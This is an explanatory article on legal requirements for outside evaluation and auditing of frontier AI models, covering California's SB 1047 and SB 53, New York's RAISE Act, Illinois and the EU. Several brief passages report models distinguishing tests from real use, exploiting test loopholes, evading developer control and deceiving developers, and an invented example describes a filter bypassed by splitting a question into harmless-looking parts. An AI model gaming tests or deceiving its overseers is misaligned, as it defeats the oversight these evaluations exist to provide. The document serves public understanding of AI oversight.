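# Legal requirements for outside evaluation and auditing of frontier AI models

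## What is outside evaluation, and how can a law bring it about?

In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for an AI company check one of its models or the company itself. Until recently, companies decided for themselves whether to invite such checks. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted rules that require outside checks, make companies disclose them, or regulate the people who carry them out.

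The rules concern frontier models, which usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that California's governor requested, describes them as the most capable of a wider class called foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many purposes. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

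Before releasing such a model, the developer tries to find out what harm it could do, either through misuse or on its own. Staff ask it questions a weapon-maker would need answered, have it try to break into practice computer networks, and watch whether it tries to evade their controls. They also attack their own safeguards. The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand, adds protections if the model has crossed it, and decides whether to release the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

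One reason for outside evaluation is that a company testing its own model loses money if the release is delayed. Outsiders also see little of the testing. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, they argue that government can build on a company's expertise so long as somebody independently verifies its safety claims. California's legislature raised a related concern in the opening findings of SB 53, its frontier AI law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

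Test results are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. Outside testers face the same difficulty, but they can at least use different methods.

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked business and government websites while their developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, and the heads of leading companies then committed themselves to independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told the station that companies may test for show, to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center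 for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that an organisation that undergoes an assessment only because the law demands it is more likely to do the minimum. Both can be right, because a law can require a company to commission a test but can hardly make it want to know the results.

### Evaluation, audit and investigation

The difference between an evaluation and an audit matters when a law requires only one of them, but people often use the terms interchangeably in public debate. Jefferson Public Radio, for instance, describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

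A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In a compliance audit, an auditor compares a company's records and conduct with what a law or the company's own published plan requires. An investigation takes place after something has gone wrong, to find the cause.

Alder is an invented company with a model called Heron. It has published a plan for managing the worst risks (US state laws call such a plan a frontier AI framework). In the plan, Alder promises that before any release its staff will ask the model 200 questions about growing and spreading pathogens. If the model answers more than 60 per cent correctly, Alder will add a filter to block such questions, and a named executive will approve the release.

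An external evaluator receives Heron a month before release. Heron answers 71 per cent of the questions correctly. With the filter on, the evaluator still gets dangerous answers in 9 attempts out of 100 by splitting one alarming question into several that look harmless. The evaluator concludes that Heron can give expert-level help with a biological weapon and that the filter can be bypassed.

The auditor comes the following spring and mostly reads documents. Alder asked the 200 questions, saw the score, switched on the filter, got the signature and published an accurate report on the day of release. The framework never promised that the filter would stop every attempt, so the auditor concludes that Alder complied.

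In the summer, an agent running on Heron empties the bank accounts of a chain of clinics. Investigators find in the logs that a customer had given the agent an administrator's password, and that a faulty update had disabled Alder's monitoring for three days. Nobody had tested Heron for theft, and the update came after the auditor had left.

All three findings are correct. So anyone who assumes Heron is safe because it "passed its audit" has misunderstood what the auditor did. It would also be a mistake to assume a model is harmful because it failed such an audit, since a company that skipped half the tests it had promised could still produce a harmless model.

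California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditors, separates auditing from evaluation. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It reserves a separate title, independent verification organization, for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An earlier draft defined the covered audit as a check on whether the AI system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements in state law, which is much closer to a model evaluation.

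Investigation has the least legal backing. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows 72 hours. State officials then review the report, but neither state's reporting rules provide for sending an outside investigator to the company. The definition of an incident also leaves some dangerous behaviour to evaluators. It covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except where the deception happened in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

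### Who does the assessing

In a first-party assessment, the developer evaluates its own model. Its staff know the model best and can examine all of it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

A contracted third party is a firm, nonprofit or university group that works by agreement with the developer, usually for a fee. It can often see a model before the public does, on terms that the developer largely sets. Bauer-Kahan says that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the company to give them access again.

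Academics, journalists and hobbyists can test released models without the developer's invitation, either through the ordinary public product or by downloading models that developers make available for anyone to run. They can publish what they like, but they usually start only after release and see only what any customer sees. The developer may also close their accounts or threaten to sue. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count safe harbors for third-party evaluators, meaning legal or contractual protection for good-faith testing, among the ways to make the industry more transparent.

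Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examines frontier models, sometimes before release. It can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private firms lack, but it depends on developers' cooperation because no statute entitles it to demand access to a model.

The US state laws on frontier models deal mainly with third parties to whom the developer has given access, and their definition of "deploy" makes giving that access easier. Under SB 53, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone primarily for evaluation. Alder can therefore give Heron to an evaluator without first publishing the report that a release would require. Illinois extends this exemption to research.

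### Which models, and which risks

Legislators need a threshold that a company can check before it trains a model, and capability is hard to measure that early. They have instead based the threshold on the amount of computation used in training, and the US states also use the company's revenue.

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly identical terms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In these laws, it is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or single steps of arithmetic. The California and Illinois laws expressly count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts an already trained model. If Alder used 8 × 10^25 operations for Heron's first training run, the model would fall below the threshold, but a further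 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and these two laws would cover it.

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has the capabilities that bring "systemic risk", although the provider may argue that its model is an exception. Heron would have crossed this threshold in its first training run.

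The state laws then set apart large frontier developers, which are those that, together with the companies they control or that control them, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Alder had revenue of $80 million and no wealthy parent company, California would still require it to publish a basic transparency report on each new frontier model and to report incidents. It would not have to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments, and Illinois would not require it to hire an auditor. EU law has no comparable revenue threshold for models with systemic risk.

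None of these thresholds measures danger. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the definitions need changing. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

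"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. In the wording that California and Illinois share, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, through a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

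- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. Because it requires a "single incident", a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would fall outside it, even though the losses would total $2 billion. So would discrimination or loss of privacy, however widespread.

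The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is broader and vaguer than the American definition. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss. Evaluators who use it have more to test and less guidance on how much testing is enough.

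### Five legal techniques

**A flat mandate.** Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The audit clause has no exemption for a developer whose models seem safe. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The law requires only a compliance audit, though, so Alder could satisfy it without any outsider testing Heron.

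The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Unlike the Illinois mandate, it calls for outside model evaluation. A company that signs the code agrees to have independent external evaluators test each model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These exceptions spare companies some pointless or impossible work, but the company is the first to judge whether one applies.

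SB 53 imposes **a duty to disclose**. A large frontier developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators, but its transparency report must summarise how far they were involved, and it may lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. Any pressure to use them has to come from customers, journalists and investors who read the report. These readers have some reason to believe it, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

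**Regulation of who may audit.** Under California's AB 1405, only people on a state register may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit from January 1, 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration can keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but it does not create demand for audits.

**Legal advantages for those who submit to an audit.** A legislature can also leave audits voluntary and give those who undergo them an advantage in court. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill and not a law, is a strong example. If a licensed organisation had verified a model against a particular risk, and someone was then injured because that risk materialised, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. The injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts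 usually apply.

California considered something similar but weakened it. The first version of SB 813 to deal with AI made certification an affirmative defense, so a defendant could escape liability by proving that its model was certified at the time of the injury. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the act as passed, an audit performed to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a court may weigh it with the other evidence. This protects injured people better if the auditor was wrong, but it gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit. The Ohio bill would keep the larger reward and put some of the risk on the verifier. If a verified model caused a material harm of the kind the verification was meant to prevent, the attorney general would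 have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the public interest called for a chance to correct the problem first.

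## What audit would California's SB 1047 have required, and why did it fail?

California's legislature passed an audit mandate almost two years before Illinois adopted its own. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, 2024, and the Senate passed it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

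### What the auditor would have checked

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the developer of a "covered model" to hire an auditor. A covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A company that adapted an existing covered model also counted as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue threshold, so Alder would have needed an auditor even as a small company if the computing for Heron had cost enough.

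The auditor would have checked the developer's compliance with proposed section 22603, which contained its main safety duties. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and adopt a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a frontier AI framework. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Each year, it had to review the safeguards and send a statement of compliance to the state's attorney general. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

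Some of the bill's requirements would have been easy to audit, such as the requirement to report an incident within 72 hours. The bill also required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. But an auditor would have had much more trouble applying the terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in one of several listed ways, or another harm of comparable gravity, but it did not define "mass casualties".

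So although this was a compliance audit, the auditor would have had to judge whether the model was safe enough. Alder's auditor would have had to decide both whether the company had kept its promises and whether it was reasonable to release Heron with such a leaky filter. But the clause did not require tests on Heron by the auditor, who could have reached a conclusion from Alder's own records.

### The report and the penalties

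The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply;
- any violations found, with recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Under the bill, the auditor could see unredacted material where the work required it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the same copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full version. The developer could redact a passage only if this was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws made confidential. It had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. If Alder withdrew Heron in 2029, it would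 have to keep even the first report until 2034.

A bad report would not have taken a model off the market. The developer would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the attorney general could have used the violations listed in the report as a starting point for a lawsuit. Developers could have been fined only for violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $120 million of computing, those limits would have been $12 million and $36 million. A developer that skipped its audit, with no such harm or threat, would have faced a court order to comply but no fine.

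The bill also forbade auditors to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report, but drafting mistakes in the penalty clause make the penalty unclear. The clause singles out auditors who violate paragraph 6 of the audit clause, but that paragraph requires developers to publish the report, and the ban on false statements is in paragraph 7. A deliberate lie would still have been punishable, because the penalty clause also covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly violate any of the other paragraphs. The penalty clause sets a maximum of $50,000 for a first violation, but its wording ties that limit to the separate rules for operators of large computing clusters. It allows up to $100,000 for any subsequent violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

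The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, gives the fine for a lying auditor as $50,000 per violation, and this is probably what the drafters intended. That is little compared with the $100 million or more that the model cost to train. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which an auditing firm might have feared more.

### Who would have regulated the auditors

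The bill left most questions about how audits would be conducted, including what made an auditor independent, to California's existing Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have had to issue binding rules to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the audits. It would have had to consider existing auditing standards and consult academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community. The rules would also have had to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

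A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve any rule before it took effect. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, with Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Nobody on the board could have a financial interest in a company it regulated. The bill reserved no seat for someone with auditing experience, although approving the audit rules was one of the board's main tasks.

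A more serious flaw was the timetable, which required developers to hire auditors from January 2026, a year before the state's rules were due. Until the rules arrived, the clause's only standard was that auditors follow "best practices for auditors", and hardly anyone would have had experience auditing a frontier developer against a statute. The first reports might therefore have differed widely in what they checked and how strictly.

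### How the audit entered the bill

This flaw seems to have arisen late in the drafting. The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, and the earliest versions relied on the developer's own judgment. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they started training a model.

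As of early June, the bill required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", but did not require them to use outside auditors. A proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, would run an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. Developers could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities.

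The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, under Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed removing this exemption and making outside audits compulsory. The Senate had already approved the bill 32 to 1 without this mandate. Starting on January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, according to the committee's analysis for the June 18 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Frontier Model Division would accredit auditors for three years at a time.

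This would have been a much stronger requirement than the one that passed, because an auditor could have stopped a release by refusing the certificate. It would also have given a private firm a decision worth a great deal of money to the developer that paid it.

By the start of August, the bill had replaced the certificate with a requirement that developers retain an auditor. Later that month, the legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave the power to regulate audits to the Government Operations Agency. On August 19, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave the starting date as January 1, 2028, but the text that passed ten days later moved it to 2026. Under the original date, auditors would have had the state's rules for a year before their first audit.

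### Arguments for and against the audit

Most of the public dispute about SB 1047 concerned issues other than the audit, such as the bill's cost to startups, its effect on open-source models and the duty to be able to shut a model down. The committee quoted the bill's sponsors and the trade associations that opposed it, but the quoted statements make general arguments and do not discuss the audit.

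The committee based its own case on the companies' incentives. Its analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who said their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee added that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, an audit would be little burden to an honest company and would expose any company whose claims were untrue.

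Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, criticized the audit in a letter to Wiener on August 2. It argued that the audit would burden startups, that competitors could obtain confidential information from the reports through a public records request, and that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety.

The final text addressed the worry about confidentiality by allowing redactions for trade secrets and exempting reports held by the attorney general from the public records law. The argument about startups is weak for the audit in particular. The firm claimed that startups would cross the $100 million threshold because many had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. Its complaint that adapted models had no minimum cost was stronger, and the final text added the $10 million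 floor. The bill left the problem of standards unresolved, since they were not due until 2027, after the first audits.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, changed its position over the summer. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) opposed "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. It wanted the state to require companies to publish their protocols and be truthful about them, but to let companies decide the contents and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed. It argued that safety testing was too new for the state to know which precautions worked. Anthropic did not discuss the audit clause in the letter, but it warned that the bill might accidentally prevent outside testing, because a developer might have to test a model before letting anyone else test it. The bill's final text expressly allowed use of a model for "reasonable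 evaluation" before the release requirements were met.

After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in a second letter that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic (2024) listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field. It also observed that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify whether companies followed their safety plans. This is perhaps the best argument for an audit in the whole debate, although Anthropic used it to argue for transparency by any means.

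The audit clause still worried Anthropic, which feared that auditors judging "reasonable care" under a state agency's binding rules could bring back the pre-harm enforcement that the amendments had mostly removed. The clause might produce a "well-functioning audit ecosystem" if the rules were good, but bad rules might lead auditors to neglect the central safety questions. That risk was real, because cautious auditors without clear standards tend to concentrate on what is easy to document.

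### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to SB 1047's scope and did not mention audits or auditors. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

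Both objections affect the audit only because it applied to the same models. The legislature could have met them by changing which models the bill covered, without changing what it required auditors to do.

Newsom's remaining complaint was that regulation must keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence, and that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This complaint could also apply to an audit that begins before its standards are settled. But the bill required its audit rules to be reissued every year and to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom praised in the same message for its evidence-based work. He described the Board of Frontier Models without criticising it.

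Newsom did not object to the bill's liability rules either, though they were among its most disputed parts. Courts would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz had complained at length about new civil liability. Newsom instead called for "severe consequences for bad actors" and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the claim that the state had no role.

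The veto is poor evidence of whether Newsom would have accepted compulsory audits in a different bill, because he had to sign or reject SB 1047 as a whole. He also may not have given all his reasons in his veto message, and business groups had lobbied against the bill since the spring. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said that the bill would have stifled innovation. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

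Newsom then convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener left the audit requirement out of his next bill, SB 53.

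## Why do California and New York ask for disclosure instead of an audit?

In 2025 Wiener proposed another bill, SB 53, which required large AI developers to publish information about their safety work. For part of that summer the bill also required an audit, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. An audit clause was also removed from New York's RAISE Act.

### What the governor's experts recommended

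In June 2025, the working group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its final report. Bommasani and colleagues declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but they called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology that is new and spreading fast. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. Their backgrounds are also more varied, so they may notice problems that a developer's staff would miss, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

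That last point doesn't fit the usual audit well. The report distinguishes third parties from "second-party contractors", and an auditor hired and paid by the developer also has a contract with the developer. Much of the praise for third parties therefore applies better to independent researchers. The report does support auditing elsewhere, counting third-party auditing among the lessons from the history of other industries and suggesting that developers might show some information only to a government agency or a credible auditor. But none of its eight principles calls for a compulsory audit.

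On disclosure, the report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. They averaged 47 per cent for disclosing risks and 31 per cent for disclosing what they did to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish more about the tests run before release, including those run by outsiders. They thought readers needed to know how much time and access the outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to report their findings, because the public might otherwise mistake a brief, restricted test for an assurance of safety.

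The report also warned that transparency is often not enough without a way to verify what companies publish. It described its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase that supporters of SB 53 kept using after the bill lost its main means of verification.

### The audit clause of July 2025

SB 53 had passed the Senate 37 to 0 and did not require an audit when it reached the Assembly in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pressed for compulsory audits, as it had with SB 1047. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the committee reported that Wiener had agreed to add an audit requirement.

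From January 1, 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported on two matters:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol (the bill's name at the time for a frontier AI framework), and any substantial failures in the past year;
- any part of the protocol that was too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had complied.

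This task was narrower than the one in SB 1047, whose auditor would have had to decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Under the new clause, the developer's own plan was the standard. The second question would have discouraged developers from evading the audit by promising little in vague terms. If Alder's protocol had promised only "appropriate" testing of Heron, the auditor would have had to report that nobody could check the promise.

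The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it produced to comply with the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in foundation model safety. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

The public would have learned little from an individual audit. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. These summaries would have been exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general would have published only anonymised, aggregated information from them once a year. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required each developer to publish a redacted copy of its audit report.

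The committee argued that developers should not assess themselves, just as students should not grade their own exams. It acknowledged an objection from comments on the working group's draft that there were few qualified evaluators, no settled evaluation standards, and serious obstacles to accessing models. Its answer was to wait until 2030, a delay it called a "four-year runway". It also saw the mandate as industrial policy, reasoning that government can create a market that serves the public when ordinary commerce would not.

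### How the bill lost its audit

Eight weeks later, the clause had been removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and prepared for a September 11 hearing, lists the removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee gave no more specific reason, and it noted that the clause had been in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

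The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright, and CalChamber and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. But the letters that the committee quoted in July responded to a version without an audit, so they contain no argument against one. The legislature may have dropped the audit as part of a general bargain. In the same round of changes, it raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

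The record is clearer on why the legislature reduced the disclosure duties. The July bill required developers to publish their testing procedures and security practices "in specific detail", which CalChamber's coalition compared to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The coalition asked the legislature to drop the new transparency report and let companies rely on the documents they already published, with "only a high-level summary" of evaluations and of any third-party involvement. The legislature kept the report but required only summaries in it. In September the coalition thanked the legislature for that change, though it still wanted other changes.

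Anthropic supported the September version of SB 53. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. That is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, but it doesn't explain who would do the verifying, and an audit against a company's own plan would hardly have been a technical mandate.

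### What SB 53 requires developers to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, addresses outside evaluators in two provisions. Both apply only to large frontier developers.

The first concerns the frontier AI framework, in which the developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. The fifth is using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them. The developer doesn't have to use third parties, but it must comply with its own framework, so skipping an outside test it has promised breaks the law. This gives voluntary promises some force, but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to make fewer of them. A developer can withdraw a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

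The second concerns the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Among other things, the report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risk. The act defines neither "extent" nor "third-party evaluator". The legislature took out much of what was in the July draft.

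| What a reader might want to know | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders assess the model? | Required | Required, in summary |
| What did they find? | Required for evaluators under contract | A summary, if their assessment was part of the framework |
| How much access did they have before release, and for how long? | Required | Not required |
| Were they independent? | Required | Not required |
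| Did the developer restrict their work or what they could say? | Required | Not required |
| Could outsiders repeat the developer's own assessments? | Required, in the protocol | Not required |

The dropped items are largely those that Bommasani and colleagues had considered crucial for interpreting an outside test. The act encourages developers to go further and follow industry best practice but expressly does not require it. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

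Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for the public to follow. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and the act doesn't require them to mention outside evaluators.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what large frontier developers say about following their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an evaluator wrongly told Alder that it had finished its tests, and Alder reasonably believed this, Alder could probably repeat the claim without penalty.

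A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is just under 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

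The attorney general must first learn that a statement is false. The act protects whistleblowers among the employees who manage the most serious risks, and they may be the most likely source. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection. The committee pointed out that auditors and outside testers lost it as a result, although they are often best able to contradict what a developer publishes about their work.

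### What a developer without outside evaluators would publish

Suppose Alder has revenue of $900 million and decides to release Heron without outside evaluation. Its framework would need a passage on third parties, which could be as short as this: "Alder's own staff assess catastrophic risk. We do not currently use third parties for this purpose, and we review this policy every year."

On the day of release, Alder would publish its transparency report. The first part would list Alder's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output Heron supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The second part would summarise the risk assessment. Alder would report that its staff asked Heron 200 questions about pathogens, that Heron's score of 71 per cent exceeded the company's limit of 60, that no third-party evaluators took part, and that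 Alder had added a filter and obtained the executive's approval.

That report would comply with the law. Alder wouldn't have to explain why it used no outside evaluators or what they might have tested. In the earlier version of this example, an external evaluator got dangerous answers past the filter in 9 out of 100 attempts. Without that evaluator, Alder might not know about the weakness, in which case it couldn't disclose it.

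Suppose Alder hires a consultant for two days, allows her to test only the finished product, and forbids her to publish anything. Alder could truthfully report that "an external expert assessed Heron for biological risk before release," which sounds much better than "none." Under the July draft, Alder would have had to disclose the two days and the restrictions. Under the enacted law, it can omit these details unless the omission makes the statement misleading. If it does omit them, a reader can't distinguish this test from a month of thorough work.

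Alder would break the law if it claimed that independent experts had tested Heron when none had. It would also break the law if it released Heron without an outside test it had promised in its framework, even if it admitted this in the report.

A developer can include all this information in the system card or model card that AI companies already publish with new models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted two examples from 2025, before the law existed. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold, and that a version in the following months might be able to help significantly with major cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that its o3 and o4-mini models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. These warnings were useful and candid, but both companies had set their own thresholds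 and decided for themselves how close their models had come. If a card added that outsiders "were involved", readers still would not know whether the outsiders agreed.

The committee also thought that if a company publishes its thresholds, outside experts can test the released model against them and see whether they get the same result. SB 53 still requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, so some of this checking is possible. But it can start only after the model is released, and a vague description would be hard to test.

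### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included an audit requirement. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues cited bills in New York and Illinois as examples of state proposals that included annual third-party audits. By the following month, the RAISE Act had passed both houses, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the audit "arguably the most significant difference" between it and SB 53.

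In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, covering reporting deadlines, penalties and other differences, but it no longer mentioned an audit requirement in the New York bill. SB 53 had just lost its own audit requirement, so one in the RAISE Act would have been the most striking difference between the bills. Both the July and September analyses cited an amended draft of the New York bill, known as print A. Most likely, New York's legislature removed the audit clause between that draft and the final vote, and the committee's July comparison described the older text. Anyone who relied on that comparison would believe that New York had required audits.

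Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Like California, New York now relies mainly on what developers publish and report, and doesn't require an outside audit. Levi and colleagues therefore treat the annual audit in Illinois as going further than both laws.

### Was it too early to require audits?

The best argument for disclosure alone is that auditing of frontier AI was too immature to mandate. An auditor needs a standard to measure against, and in 2025 there was little agreement on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities or how much testing was enough. If a law requires audits before anyone knows what they should check, companies will buy whatever audits are available, and the public may trust a model because of an audit that examined the wrong things. Disclosure carries less of this risk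 and produces information that can help develop better standards later.

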